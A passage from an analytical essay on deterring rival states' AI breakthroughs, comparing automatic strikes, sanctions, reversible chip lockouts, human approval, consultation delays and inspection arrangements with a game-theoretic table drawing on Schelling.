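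The size of the tradeoff depends on the change. The figures below again assume that B gains 10 by crossing undetected and loses 30 if A strikes, and that A's analysts wrongly report a crossing in 2% of months. A responds to 60% of true crossings. As before, the more often A responds by mistake, the more likely it must be to respond to a true crossing in order to deter B.

| A's order | Chance that A responds to a true crossing | Chance of a mistaken response within two years | Chance of response needed to deter B | Does B hold back? |
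|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike within 72 hours | 60% | 38% | 54% | yes, narrowly |
| Sanctions first, strike only if B continues | 60% | 38%, sanctions only | 82% | no |
| Shutdown that A can reverse | 60% | 38%, for three months | 33% | yes |
| Same, but B can restore its systems in six months | 60% | 38%, for three months | 70% | no |
| Official who approves 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones | 48% | 5% | 29% | yes |
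| Official who approves 40% of both | 24% | 18% | 38% | no |
| One month for consultation | 45% | 9% | 32% | yes |

**A graded first step** makes mistakes much less harmful. B loses 4 from the sanctions in the table, compared with 30 from a strike. But B now has little to lose by testing the line. If A notices, B stops and has lost 4, and if A doesn't, B has its breakthrough. A still stops most attempts, but it no longer discourages them. Schelling pointed out that secure nuclear forces on both sides make a limited reprisal more believable, because neither side expects the other to answer it with an all-out attack. For the same reason, states may use limited reprisals more often.

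**A reversible response** can deter better than a strike because B loses more if the report was true than if it was false. In the table, B loses 1 for each month of a shutdown. A ends the shutdown after three months if it finds a mistake, but keeps it up for two years if B really crossed. However, A can't be certain that the response will last. If B's engineers can restore their systems in six months, the threat fails, and A has revealed how it got in. Patell and Guest proposed keeping chips abroad to back promises of restraint, and their idea suggests another version. A and B could each keep some of their chips in a neutral country and use them remotely. After a trigger, the host would lock the chips, and it could unlock them if the report proved false. Nobody would have to attack anything, but a state could avoid the penalty by doing its most sensitive work at home.

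**A required human decision** helps only if the person can tell true reports from false ones. An official who is merely reluctant will block an attack in either case, which leaves B free to cross the line. The order was also meant to overcome reluctance, and if the president can reconsider whether an attack is worthwhile, B will expect her to decide that it isn't. A could keep more of the threat by having the official decide only whether B had crossed the line, with the response following from the answer. The official would need independent evidence, and B would have a reason to mislead or threaten that person.

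**A delay for consultation** gives B time to prove its innocence. The table is based on the assumption that inspectors clear up 80% of false reports within the month, but that a quarter of true crossings get beyond A's reach in that time. If B's AI could go from the first sign to a breakthrough in three weeks, every true crossing would get beyond A's reach, and A's threat would be useless. B could also attack A's response forces during the month, so a delay is safe only if those forces can survive an attack.

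A can gain this time without giving up the automatic response. Patell and Guest describe a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Similarly, A's response could go ahead at the end of the month unless its government cancelled it. Patell and Guest note that making such schemes easy to cancel weakens the threat, but without any way to cancel, A would have no protection against a false report.

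**Separate triggers** would make one side's attack less likely to set off the other's order. Only evidence about research in A's laboratory, such as electricity readings or inspectors' reports, could activate B's order. A different agency would handle intrusions into B's own networks, and it could recommend retaliation but not activate the order. If separation cut the chance that one side's attack sets off the other's order from 50% to 5%, the chance of a two-sided exchange within two years would fall from 31% to 3%, not counting retaliation that a government chose deliberately.

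The drawback is that attacking becomes less frightening. If A thought separation made retaliation less likely, its expected loss from attacking might fall from 60 to 45, below the 50 it would lose from B's breakthrough. A would then prefer to attack even without a standing order. B could deter A again by making clear that it would still choose to retaliate, which requires forces that survive A's attack.

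### What to hide and what to show

Most of these changes need either forces that can survive an attack or good evidence about laboratories, and the two can conflict. Schelling pointed out that inspectors who learn where a state's missiles are can also tell its enemy where to aim. When storm winds once immobilised a large share of the American bomber force, a rival with inspectors on the airfields would have known it was safe to attack.

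Suppose A and B move their cyber units and laboratories underground, which raises the chance that a victim can still respond from 70% to 90%. In the earlier example, a government would then strike first only if it put the risk of attack above 83%, instead of 36%. But each side's analysts would also see less, and false triggers would occur in 5% of months instead of 2%. The chance that A attacks by mistake within two years would rise from 38% to 71%. If the two states opened everything to inspection instead, false triggers would become rare, but each would know exactly what to destroy to prevent a response.

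The two states could avoid much of this conflict by hiding their response forces and opening their laboratories to inspectors. A's inspectors don't need to know where B's cyber units are to find out who does the research in B's laboratory. This works only if the military systems and the research run on separate computers, because otherwise an inspector in the data centre is also inspecting the response force. Governments may resist separating them, since their armed forces will want the best AI, which will be in the largest data centres.

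Making laboratories harder to destroy gives a rival less reason to attack, but it also makes the rival's threat less of a deterrent. Suppose B spreads its AI programme over four sites, all open to inspection, and A has to destroy all four to stop it. If A has a 70% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is 24%. Even if A notices 60% of crossings, B faces only a 14% chance of losing its programme, well below the 25% needed to deter it. A state that protects its laboratories this way is therefore asking its rival to give up the threat and rely on being able to withstand a breakthrough.

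The order of these changes also matters, because A might strike before B had finished protecting its laboratories. Both states could start with their response forces, which would make it safer to wait, and then open their laboratories to inspection. They could spread the laboratories out last, at the same pace and with each side watching the other. Schelling thought bombers on alert would have to stand down in much the same way.
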